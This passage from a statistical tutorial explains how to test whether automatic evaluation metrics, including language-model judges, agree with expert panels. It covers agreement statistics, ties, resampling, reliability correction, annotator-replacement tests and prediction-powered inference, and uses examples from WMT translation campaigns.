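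A greater concern is that readers can't tell whether the seventh reviewer was careless or had a different clinical view, because Badawi and colleagues report agreement only among the six reviewers they kept. Carelessness would make a reviewer disagree with everybody, whereas a reviewer with a different clinical view would disagree with the experts but apply that view consistently.

Training reviewers towards a gold standard is a reasonable way to find out whether other people can apply a scheme. It becomes circular if the organiser then uses their ratings as evidence that the scheme captures what matters, because the workshop has taught them to agree with the scheme's authors. Badawi and colleagues note that the experts' code was among the reviewers' most common choices in 84.1% of cases, and take this as a sign that it wasn't eccentric, but the reviewers had already attended the workshop.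 A test of a metric would have the same problem if the experts were trained with the metric's gold labels as the right answers, since the experts and the metric would then agree partly because they had learned from the same source.

Kraus and Kroll retell a warning about pursuing agreement for its own sake. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

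Training can teach experts to rate the way the metric does, but an organiser can avoid most of this by limiting what the training covers. Experts need to know who will use the output, what the points on the scale mean and how to record a defect, but they shouldn't see the metric's scores, gold labels or definitions. Practice outputs should stay out of the final test. The organiser should keep the ratings from before the training and compare the metric with both sets. If agreement is higher after training, the instructions may have caused the increase.

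Researchers should write down the rules for excluding raters before anyone sees the results. It is fair to remove a rater who accepts outputs with obvious planted errors, or who gives very different ratings to the same output a week apart. Disagreement with the metric is never a valid reason, since the panel is there to detect such disagreement. If an exclusion depends on judgement, the report should give the results with and without that rater.

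### Disagreement that training shouldn't remove

Even careful, well-trained experts may want different things. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much the answer depends on the person. If two people count the names in a document and get different numbers, at least one has made an error, but they may disagree about whether a question calls for a personal opinion because their beliefs differ. When Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people to make that judgement about 50 questions, agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.21. They didn't consider the study a failure, because they had recruited people who resembled the product's users and wanted to know the range of their views.

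Most professional work lies between these cases. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall preferences with the same expert's ratings of individual qualities. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Each profile rests on at most 30 pairs, so the details are unreliable, but it is plausible that experts' priorities differ in this way. A researcher exploring a new topic needs wide coverage, while one who is about to cite a claim needs to trust the reference.

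Repeated ratings can help separate real differences in experts' standards from noise. After some weeks, the organiser gives each expert a few of the same outputs again in a different order. If experts agree with themselves 90% of the time but with one another only 55% of the time, they have stable but different standards. If they agree with themselves only 60% of the time, most of the disagreement is noise, and clearer instructions or more ratings should reduce it. Written reasons also help show whether a rating reflects an expert's needs ("I need the primary source") or a mistake ("I missed the second page").

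Averaging is the right way to handle noise in ratings, but it hides differences in what the experts need. Suppose half the panel gives System A a 5 and the other half gives it a 1, while everyone gives System B a 3. Both systems average 3, so a metric that scores them equally would seem valid, even though no expert rated them equally. If the two halves of the panel represent two departments, each department's ratings should be averaged and compared with the metric separately. If the organisation can buy only one system, somebody has to decide whose needs count for more, because adding experts to the panel won't settle that question.

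## Measuring how well the metric tracks the panel

Once the experts have finished, every output has a panel rating and a metric score. The next step is to summarise how well the two agree. The choice of statistic matters because the same metric can look nearly perfect by one statistic and useless by another.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose a panel rates five systems from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them from 0 to 100.

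| System | Average expert rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 4.3 | 60 |
| F | 4.2 | 61 |
| G | 4.1 | 62 |
| H | 4.0 | 63 |
| J | 1.0 | 20 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With metric scores $x_i$, expert ratings $y_i$ and averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

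The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau counts pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if the metric and the experts put the same system ahead, and discordant if they don't. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} \qquad\qquad \text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{C + D} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Tau and pairwise accuracy therefore contain the same information, but pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to a manager.

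| Statistic | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Do scores rise in proportion to ratings? | 0.99 |
| Spearman | Do scores and ratings give similar ranks? | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | Do more pairs agree than disagree? | −0.2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often does the metric put the better system ahead? | 40% |

The Pearson correlation is so high because J is far worse than the others, and one distant point can determine the line. The other statistics show that the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order. A buyer who went by the metric would choose H, the worst of the four. Pearson is the right choice when the size of a difference matters, for example if a firm wants to predict correction time from the score. Tau uses only the order of the systems, so misordering E and F counts as much as misordering E and J.

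The organisers of the WMT translation campaigns have switched statistics several times because of such trade-offs. According to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), they used Spearman correlation until 2013, then mainly Pearson, and pairwise accuracy from 2021, partly because outlying systems had too much influence on Pearson.

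### Five systems give only ten pairs

A metric can rank five systems in 120 different orders. If the metric were unrelated to quality, each order would be equally likely. One order matches the experts' exactly, four reverse a single pair, nine reverse two and fifteen reverse three. These counts give an exact p-value, which is the probability that an unrelated metric would produce a result at least this extreme. The two-sided p-value also counts equally extreme results in the opposite direction.

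| Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 2/120 = 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 10/120 = 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 80% | 28/120 = 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 70% | 58/120 = 0.48 |

With five systems, only a perfect match is significant at the usual 5% level, so a tau of 0.8 could reflect either a good metric or chance. With four, even a perfect match isn't significant (p = 2/24, or 0.083). With seven systems, the result is still significant if up to three of the 21 pairs are reversed, and with ten, up to 11 of the 45. The correlation of 0.70 that Hwang and colleagues found after leaving out Elicit also came from five systems, so it could easily be due to chance.

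The organiser can get more pairs by adding older versions of the systems or the same systems with different instructions. These additions should be about as good as the systems under consideration, because adding more systems like J would raise every statistic in the first table without making the metric more useful for choosing between E and H.

It also matters which pair the metric reversed. If the experts could barely separate the two systems, the reversal is hardly an error. Thompson and colleagues therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which takes account of how certain each difference is. For every pair of systems, the researcher randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each input, recalculates the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one is a one-sided p-value. A value near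 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means that the second is, and 0.5 means that nothing separates them. The researcher does this once with the experts' ratings ($p^h$) and once with the metric's scores ($p^m$). For $N$ systems,

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|\,p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

| Experts' p-value | Metric's p-value | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in SPA |
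|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

SPA also distinguishes between metrics better than pairwise accuracy does. In one WMT comparison of 14 translation systems, 21 metrics had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, but all 21 had different SPA scores. Over six such comparisons, the number of significant differences between metrics was 31% higher with SPA. WMT adopted SPA in 2024.

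However, a small panel can inflate SPA. If neither the expert ratings nor the metric scores separate any of the systems, both p-values are effectively random numbers between 0 and 1, and two such numbers differ by a third on average. SPA is then about 0.67, even though the metric contains no information. Anyone reporting SPA from a few dozen ratings should also report how many pairs of systems the experts could separate.

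### Ties between single outputs

Individual outputs often receive the same rating, although averages over many outputs are almost never equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that annotators gave the same score to both translations in 53% of the English–German pairs studied, usually because neither had any errors. A good metric should treat such pairs as equal.

Most versions of Kendall's tau give no credit for this. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, human annotators give six translations the error scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and reverses one. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, inventing differences between translations that the annotators considered equal, and gets nine pairs right. A common version, tau-b, rates the two metrics almost the same (0.78 and 0.77). Deutsch and colleagues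 instead propose a pairwise accuracy that counts ties:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Here $T_{both}$ is the number of pairs tied in both the ratings and the metric. The two metrics now score 0.93 and 0.60.

Metrics that score to many decimal places almost never produce exact ties. To treat them fairly, Deutsch and colleagues count two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, which they choose to maximise the accuracy. They call this tie calibration. The best threshold can change from one dataset to another, especially if the share of ties changes, so an organiser who wants to use a threshold on new outputs should test it on outputs that weren't used to choose it.

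The accuracy also needs a baseline. On the English–German data, a metric that called every pair a tie would score 0.534, while the best real metric scored 0.605. That seven-point lead is more informative than either score alone.

Ties can also remove difficult cases from an analysis. When a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined for that sentence, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. On the 773 sentences where the metric MaTESe had a tau-b value, it averaged 0.281 and Metric-X averaged 0.296. But Metric-X had values for 1,133 sentences, and its average over all of them was 0.270, so MaTESe seemed to be the better metric.

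### Why the best metric differs between the two levels

Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric's score for system $i$ on input $j$ and $y_{ij}$ the experts' rating. With $M$ inputs and any agreement statistic $A$,

$$\text{system level} = A\big(\bar{x}_i,\ \bar{y}_i\big) \qquad\qquad \text{item level} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} A\big(x_{ij},\ y_{ij}\big)$$

The item-level figure compares the systems' outputs for one input at a time and averages over inputs. In the 2025 WMT comparison, Lavie and colleagues used SPA at the system level and accuracy with tie calibration at the item level. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs. Metrics share a rank if the test found no significant difference between them.

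| Metric | How it works | System-level rank | SPA | Item-level rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model, no reference | 1 | 0.849 | 18 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model | 1 | 0.846 | 5 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word meanings to the reference | 4 | 0.791 | 1 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap with the reference | 4 | 0.789 | 2 | 0.554 |
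| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation | 16 | 0.572 | 17 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Reads only the source text | 19 | 0.509 | 37 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems, but on single segments it did no better than Sentinel-cand, a baseline that by design can't check whether a translation has the right meaning. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the unusually difficult texts and long segments may have contributed to the odd results. They repeated the system-level analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy and got nearly the same scores, so SPA isn't the cause.

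Ties may explain part of GPT-4.1's poor result on segments. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source text the same score, so it is right only when the annotators also gave equal scores, as they did for about 19% of pairs. Language models tend to give round scores and produce many more ties than that. In the 2022 data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, a metric based on GPT-4 tied 70% of the English–German pairs. On single segments, each tie counts as an error if the annotators gave different scores, but ties mostly disappear when scores are averaged over a test set.

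Averaging also removes random errors, even frequent ones. If experts consider one system's output better on every input, and a metric with independent errors agrees with them on only 55% of inputs, the metric will still score that system higher on most of 400 inputs about 97.5% of the time.

WMT's item-level figure measures whether a metric can pick the best of several translations of the same text, which is too narrow for many buyers. A firm that has already chosen a system needs to know which of its outputs are bad, and testing a metric for that requires computing agreement over all of that system's outputs. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports tau both within each source text and pooled over all translations. A pooled figure mixes comparisons between translations of the same text with comparisons across texts, and a metric can do well on it just by giving lower scores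 to translations of hard texts.

### Resampling systems and inputs

A correlation needs a margin of error, which researchers usually estimate by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. Each draw takes all the outputs for an input, all the outputs from a system, or both, because drawing single outputs would break up the comparisons.

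Whether to resample only the inputs or the systems too depends on the intended conclusion. If only the inputs are resampled, the interval applies to these systems on new inputs. A buyer who also wants to use the metric on next year's systems needs to resample both. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) tested the options on three sets of human-rated summaries. They split the systems and the inputs in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation in the other.

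| What they resampled | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues aim for 95%, which is too high because the correlation in the second half has its own sampling error. An accurate 95% interval would contain the result of an equally large new sample only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both systems and inputs gives intervals that are about right or somewhat too wide, while resampling only inputs gives intervals that are clearly too narrow.

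Resampling both systems and inputs often gives very wide intervals. For ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary, the interval for the system-level tau on one dataset ran from −0.09 to 0.84, even with 16 systems and 100 inputs. This means ROUGE-2 might have put the wrong system ahead in as few as 8% of pairs or as many as 55%.

Resampling systems is unreliable when there are only five. A new sample of five contains only 3.4 different systems on average. If the metric's order matches the experts' perfectly, it also does so in every new sample, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It is more honest to resample only the inputs, limit the conclusion to the five systems, and also give the exact p-value. Rating more inputs makes each system's average more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few systems.

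### Correcting for unreliable raters

Random errors in the experts' ratings lower the correlation, because they add to the spread of the ratings without being related to the metric's scores. If the reliability of the panel's average rating is known, the researcher can estimate what the correlation would be without these errors:

$$r_{corrected} = \frac{r_{observed}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.50 and a panel reliability of 0.67, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√0.67, or about 0.61. The metric tracks the panel better than the observed correlation suggested, but it still misses much of what the experts agree on.

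The reliability in the formula must be that of the ratings used to compute the correlation. If three experts each have a reliability of 0.40, their average rating has a reliability of 0.67. A researcher who used 0.40 by mistake would get a corrected correlation of 0.79 instead of 0.61. System averages are more reliable than ratings of single outputs, so their reliability must be estimated separately. The formula applies only to Pearson correlations, not to tau or pairwise accuracy.

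The corrected correlation can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly, because the formula assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the metric. If the experts and the metric both reward length or neat formatting, this shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. The formula also treats all disagreement between experts as noise, even when they disagree because they have different needs.

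Reliability is an estimate, usually from a small number of outputs. An observed correlation of 0.50 would be corrected to 0.71 if the true reliability were 0.50, but to 0.56 if it were 0.80. With low reliability, the formula can give values above 1. Researchers should therefore always report the observed correlation next to the corrected one. If the metric gives a different score each time it runs, they shouldn't correct for that noise, because the metric's users will get it too.

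### Separating an offset from a difference in ranking

A metric can rank outputs just as the experts do and still never give the same score. If the experts rate four outputs 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the metric gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all 1, but no score matches. This offset is harmless when the metric is used to compare systems, but it matters when someone sets a cut-off, such as "accept everything that scores 4 or higher".

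The simplest check is to subtract the expert's rating from the metric's score for each output, then compute the average difference $\bar{d}$ and the standard deviation $s_d$. About 95% of the differences should lie within the limits of agreement, $\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,s_d$. If the average is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the limits are −1.6 and −0.4, and adding one point to every metric score removes most of the disagreement. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the limits are −3.4 and 1.4, and adding a point helps little.

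*Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (Sadi, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to two kinds of automatic rater. It compares ratings of 15,000 app screens by a program based on design rules with ratings by three language models. The screens were rated for usability, layout and visual complexity, and the models received either a screenshot or a list of the screen's elements, which makes 18 comparisons. The models always rated usability lower than the program did, by 0.19 to 1.40 points on a five-point scale.

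The average kappa, which gave partial credit for near misses, was only 0.033. It rose to 0.072 after Sadi and colleagues subtracted the average difference in each comparison. They conclude that this difference accounts for much of the weak agreement. But 0.072 is still close to zero, so most of the disagreement must have other causes. No human rated the screens, so the study can't show whether the program or the models were closer to the truth.

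"Within one point" is a poor measure of agreement, because two raters who give only 3s and 4s will always be within one point of each other, even if they choose at random. The program and the models were within one point of each other on 43.0% to 99.5% of screens, depending on the comparison. These rates were at most 4 percentage points higher than chance would produce, and in six of the 18 comparisons they were lower.

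The organiser should calculate the average difference separately for each system. If the metric scores one system a point too low and another half a point too low, the second gains a half-point advantage, which can reverse the ranking.

### Checking the clear-cut outputs separately

One correlation over all outputs can hide failures on the easiest ones. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with MNLI and SNLI, two datasets in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to agree with the majority of the five slightly better than the people agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.72 against 0.70. But on the items where all five people gave the same answer, the model's alpha was 0.83, while the people's was 1.

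Items with split votes make any rater look good. If two people disagree on an item, their agreement on it is zero, so a third rater who guesses can't do worse. On a dataset with many such items, even a random rater therefore reaches a respectable share of the human level of agreement.

The comparison with a perfect 1 is unfair to the model, though, because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which all five people agreed, which guaranteed a human figure of 1. A fairer test is to take the items on which four people agree and compare how often the fifth person and the model each match those four. The published shares are enough to estimate this.

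| | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people, all items | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Alpha between model and majority, all items | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Model agrees with five unanimous people | 89% | 80% |
| Fifth person agrees with four unanimous people | 92% | 91% |
| Model agrees with four unanimous people | 88% | 80% |

The gap shrinks from 11 points to about 4 on MNLI but stays at about 11 on SNLI, so on SNLI the model did miss answers that were obvious to people. Current models may well do better, but the check is just as useful for them.

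The WMT campaign also had clear-cut failures, in which several systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script. Annotators rated many of these outputs below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested whether each metric could detect such translations, using the cut-off that gave it the best F1 score. For Serbian, a second annotator reached an F1 of 86%, while YiSi-1, the best metric on single segments overall, reached 47%. For Arabic, YiSi-1 reached 79%, but so many of the translations were bad that Sentinel-src reached 76% without access to any of them.

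An organiser can do the same with a small panel by sorting the outputs into those the experts agreed on and those they split on. If the metric fails mainly on the split outputs, the experts may need clearer instructions. Failures on outputs that every expert rejected are much more serious, even if they are few.

### Setting the decision rule in advance

With so many statistics to choose from, an organiser who has already seen the results can almost always find one that favours the metric. Organisers should therefore write down the rule for accepting or rejecting the metric before anyone compares its scores with the ratings. The natural standard is how well the experts agree with one another, since no single threshold for tau or kappa suits every task.

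A metric and an expert should be compared against similar targets. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.40, and the metric correlates with the average of five experts at 0.50. These figures can't be compared directly, because an average contains less noise than one expert's ratings. A single expert's ratings would correlate with the average of four colleagues at about 0.54, so against a target of similar quality, the metric is slightly worse than an expert.

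Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal test. They designed it for language models that replace human raters, but it works for any metric whose scores can be converted into the experts' scale, for example with a cut-off for acceptance that the organiser has chosen on other outputs. It needs at least three experts and, in most cases, 50 to 100 outputs. The steps are as follows:

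1. Set one expert aside. For each output, measure how well that expert's rating matches those of the remaining experts, and do the same for the metric.
2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the metric matches the others at least as well as the expert does ($\rho_m$), and the share on which the expert matches them at least as well as the metric does ($\rho_e$). Outputs where they do equally well count towards both.
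3. Test whether $\rho_m$ is significantly greater than $\rho_e - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the metric's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every expert and correct the p-values for the number of tests. The metric passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose that on 100 outputs the metric is closer to the other experts 20 times, the expert is closer 25 times, and they tie 55 times. Then $\rho_m$ is 0.75 and $\rho_e$ is 0.80. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value before correction is about 0.014, and the metric would win if it did equally well against the other experts. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the metric would lose. The recommended margin is therefore more lenient for the tasks that most need expertise. That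 makes sense if the aim is to save money, but if an error could harm someone, the organiser should choose a much smaller margin.

The test can also give a model a high score when its ratings correlate only weakly with people's. On a set of rated summaries, the ratings of one small model, Mistral 7B, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, but the model matched the other raters at least as well as a randomly chosen rater did 62% of the time. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did this only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to an uneven mix of ratings. If most summaries get the same high rating, a model that nearly always gives that rating will often match people even if it can't tell good summaries from bad. Neither model passed the test on those summaries, but the organiser should also require a minimum correlation.

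Few panels have the same experts rate everything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to panels whose members rate different outputs, provided that each output has at least three ratings. It repeatedly draws outputs and ratings at random, replaces one human rating per output with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin, by default a tenth of the experts' own disagreement. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, the alpha of the panel that includes the model must be significantly above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). With the best of several prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47.3%), but that figure is too optimistic because the prompts were chosen after seeing the results.

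About 100 outputs were often enough. Three ratings each would make 300 ratings, or 60 for each member of a panel of five. The plan for comparing two systems with 10 shared inputs yields only 20 outputs with several ratings, so an organiser who wants to replace experts has to arrange more overlap. Both tests also look only at single outputs, so a metric that passes could still favour one system, and the ranking of systems needs a separate check.

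The rule should also state how large a score difference must be before anyone acts on it. With enough outputs, even a tiny difference between two systems becomes statistically significant. Lavie and colleagues used pairs of translation systems to estimate two thresholds for each metric. A difference in metric scores has an 80% chance of being significant if it exceeds the first threshold, and there is an 80% chance that the annotators' ratings also differ significantly if it exceeds the second.

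| Metric | Metric scores differ significantly | Annotators' ratings differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| TASER-Ref | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A lead of 1.5 BLEU points is therefore probably a real difference in BLEU, but the annotators might not have noticed it. These thresholds don't carry over to other material, and they depend on how many ratings the annotators gave. An organiser can estimate a local threshold by grouping pairs of outputs for the same input by their difference in metric score, then counting how often the experts preferred the higher-scoring output. If they did so 52% of the time for differences below 2 points and 84% of the time for differences above 5, a difference below 2 points is almost no help in predicting which output experts will prefer. Differences between system averages need a separate threshold, which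 the organiser can base on earlier system comparisons if there are enough of them.

A firm that wants to use a metric to choose between systems might set three conditions. First, the metric must agree with the panel on every pair of systems that the experts can clearly separate. Second, on single outputs, it must match the other experts nearly as well as a held-out expert does. Third, it must not pass any output that all of those experts rejected. If the metric meets these conditions, the firm will use it but treat any lead below the local threshold as a tie. If it fails, the experts should keep making the decision, although combining its scores with a small set of ratings may still save them some work.

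## Correcting the metric with a small set of expert ratings

A metric that isn't good enough to replace experts can still reduce the number of ratings they have to give. In a method statisticians call prediction-powered inference, the organiser scores every output with the metric, has experts rate a random sample, and uses the difference between scores and ratings on that sample to correct the metric's overall result. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to comparing translation systems and measured how many ratings it saves.

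### Why a biased metric can give an unbiased estimate

Suppose experts rate $L$ outputs and leave $U$ unrated. Let $\bar{y}_L$ be the average expert rating, $\bar{f}_L$ the average metric score of the same outputs, and $\bar{f}_U$ the average metric score of the unrated ones. The corrected estimate of the average rating over all outputs is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_L)$$

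The term in brackets estimates how much the rated outputs happen to differ in quality from the rest. If the metric scores them higher than the rest, the experts probably rated better-than-average outputs, and the formula lowers the experts' average rating. The weight $\lambda$ determines by how much. With a weight of 0, the metric has no effect, and with a weight of 1, the result is the metric's average on the unrated outputs minus its average error on the rated ones.

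Because the rated outputs are a random sample, $\bar{f}_L$ and $\bar{f}_U$ have the same expected value, whatever the metric measures. The bracketed term is therefore zero on average, and the expected value of $\hat{\theta}$ is the true average rating. If a metric scores everything 20 points too high, both averages rise by 20 points and the error cancels. The metric can also use a different scale from the experts, because the weight converts one scale into the other.

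The metric does affect precision. If ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_y$, scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$, and the two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{L} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{U}\right) - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f}{L}$$

The first term is the sampling error of the ratings alone. The second is noise that the metric adds, and the third is noise that it removes, because ratings and scores of the same outputs tend to rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it gives the smallest variance:

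$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{U}{L+U} \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

The factor in brackets is at most 1, so at the best weight even a poor metric can't make the estimate less precise than the ratings alone. To compare two systems, the organiser uses the same formulas but replaces each rating with the difference between the two systems' ratings on the same input, and each score with the difference between their scores.

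### An example with 1,000 outputs

A firm has 1,000 outputs from one system and wants to know how many of them its experts would accept. The experts rate 100 chosen at random and accept 61%. The metric passes 82% of those 100 and 80% of the other 900, and its verdicts correlate with the experts' at 0.5.

If a share $p$ of yes-or-no judgements are yes, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.49 for the experts and 0.40 for the metric. The best weight is 0.5 × (0.49/0.40) × 0.9, or about 0.55. The estimate is then 61 + 0.55 × (80 − 82), or 60%.

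| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 80% | 1.3 points |
| Expert ratings alone | 61% | 4.9 points |
| Corrected, weight 1 | 59% | 4.7 points |
| Corrected, weight 0.55 | 60% | 4.3 points |

The estimate from the metric alone has by far the smallest standard error, but it is off by about 20 points. Scoring more outputs would shrink the standard error further without reducing that bias.

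The correction lowers the experts' standard error from 4.9 to 4.3 points. They would need about 129 ratings to get the same precision without the metric, so the metric is worth about 29 extra ratings. At 15 minutes per rating, roughly the time research reports took in the study by Hwang and colleagues, those 29 ratings would take about seven hours. The benefit depends mostly on the correlation. At 0.3 the metric would be worth 9 extra ratings, and at 0.7 it would be worth 79. Scoring more unrated outputs hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only to 4.2 points.

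For yes-or-no judgements, a simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. A correlation of 0.5 implies that the experts accepted about 72% of the rated outputs that the metric passed and 9% of those it failed. The metric passed 80.2% of all 1,000 outputs, so the estimate is 0.802 × 72% + 0.198 × 9%, which is again 60%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this calculation is as precise as the formula with the best weight, and that no other standard estimator is more precise without further information.

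### How many ratings real metrics save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six datasets from the WMT translation campaigns of 2022 to 2024. Each dataset has 11 to 17 systems and human scores for 1,098 to 1,955 inputs. Since every translation had a human score, they could treat the difference between two systems' human scores over the full dataset as the true difference. They drew 20 to 200 inputs as the rated sample, hid the human scores of 800 others, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

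The 95% confidence intervals computed only from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those computed only from the human scores.

To compare metrics, Gao and colleagues define a saving ratio. For each pair of systems $p$ and $q$, let $r_{pq}$ be the correlation, over all inputs with human scores, between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. With $N$ systems,

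$$\text{saving ratio} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p<q} r_{pq}^2$$

This ratio is the average share of ratings that the metric saves when unrated outputs greatly outnumber rated ones. At a ratio of 0.19, 81 ratings combined with the metric give an estimate as precise as 100 ratings alone.

| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving ratio | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 0.155 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
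| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.037 | 0.003 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.124 | 0.079 | 0.043 |

The best metric on each dataset saved 9% to 19% of the ratings, a useful but modest reduction. BLEU saved at most 4%. The ratio predicts real savings well. Depending on the dataset, it had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the measured number of ratings each metric saved in reaching an 80% chance of detecting a true difference.

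The saving depends on whether the metric tracks differences on single inputs, so a metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still save few expert ratings. On the Japanese–English data, the system averages of the metric embed_llama correlated at 0.97 with the human averages, but its saving ratio was 0.016.

Correcting the metric should reduce the number of expert ratings needed more when estimating one system's quality than when comparing two systems. Averaged over metrics and system pairs, the correlation between metric and human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 within a single system, but 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. When comparing two systems, it is still better to rate both on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each raised the variance of the corrected difference by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

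A small set of ratings will overestimate the saving ratio, because a squared correlation can't be negative. With $L$ rated inputs, a metric unrelated to the ratings has an expected squared correlation of about $1/(L-1)$. On more than a thousand inputs that is about 0.001, the ratio a random baseline got on two of the six datasets. On 20 inputs it is 0.05, which is higher than BLEU's ratio on any of the six datasets.

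### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Yes-or-no judgements allow an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the metric's sensitivity $s$, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its specificity $c$, the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. If the experts would accept a share $\theta$ of all outputs, the metric's pass rate is $p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

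$$\hat{\theta}_{RG} = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for language models that judge outputs, and adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which outputs humans should label.

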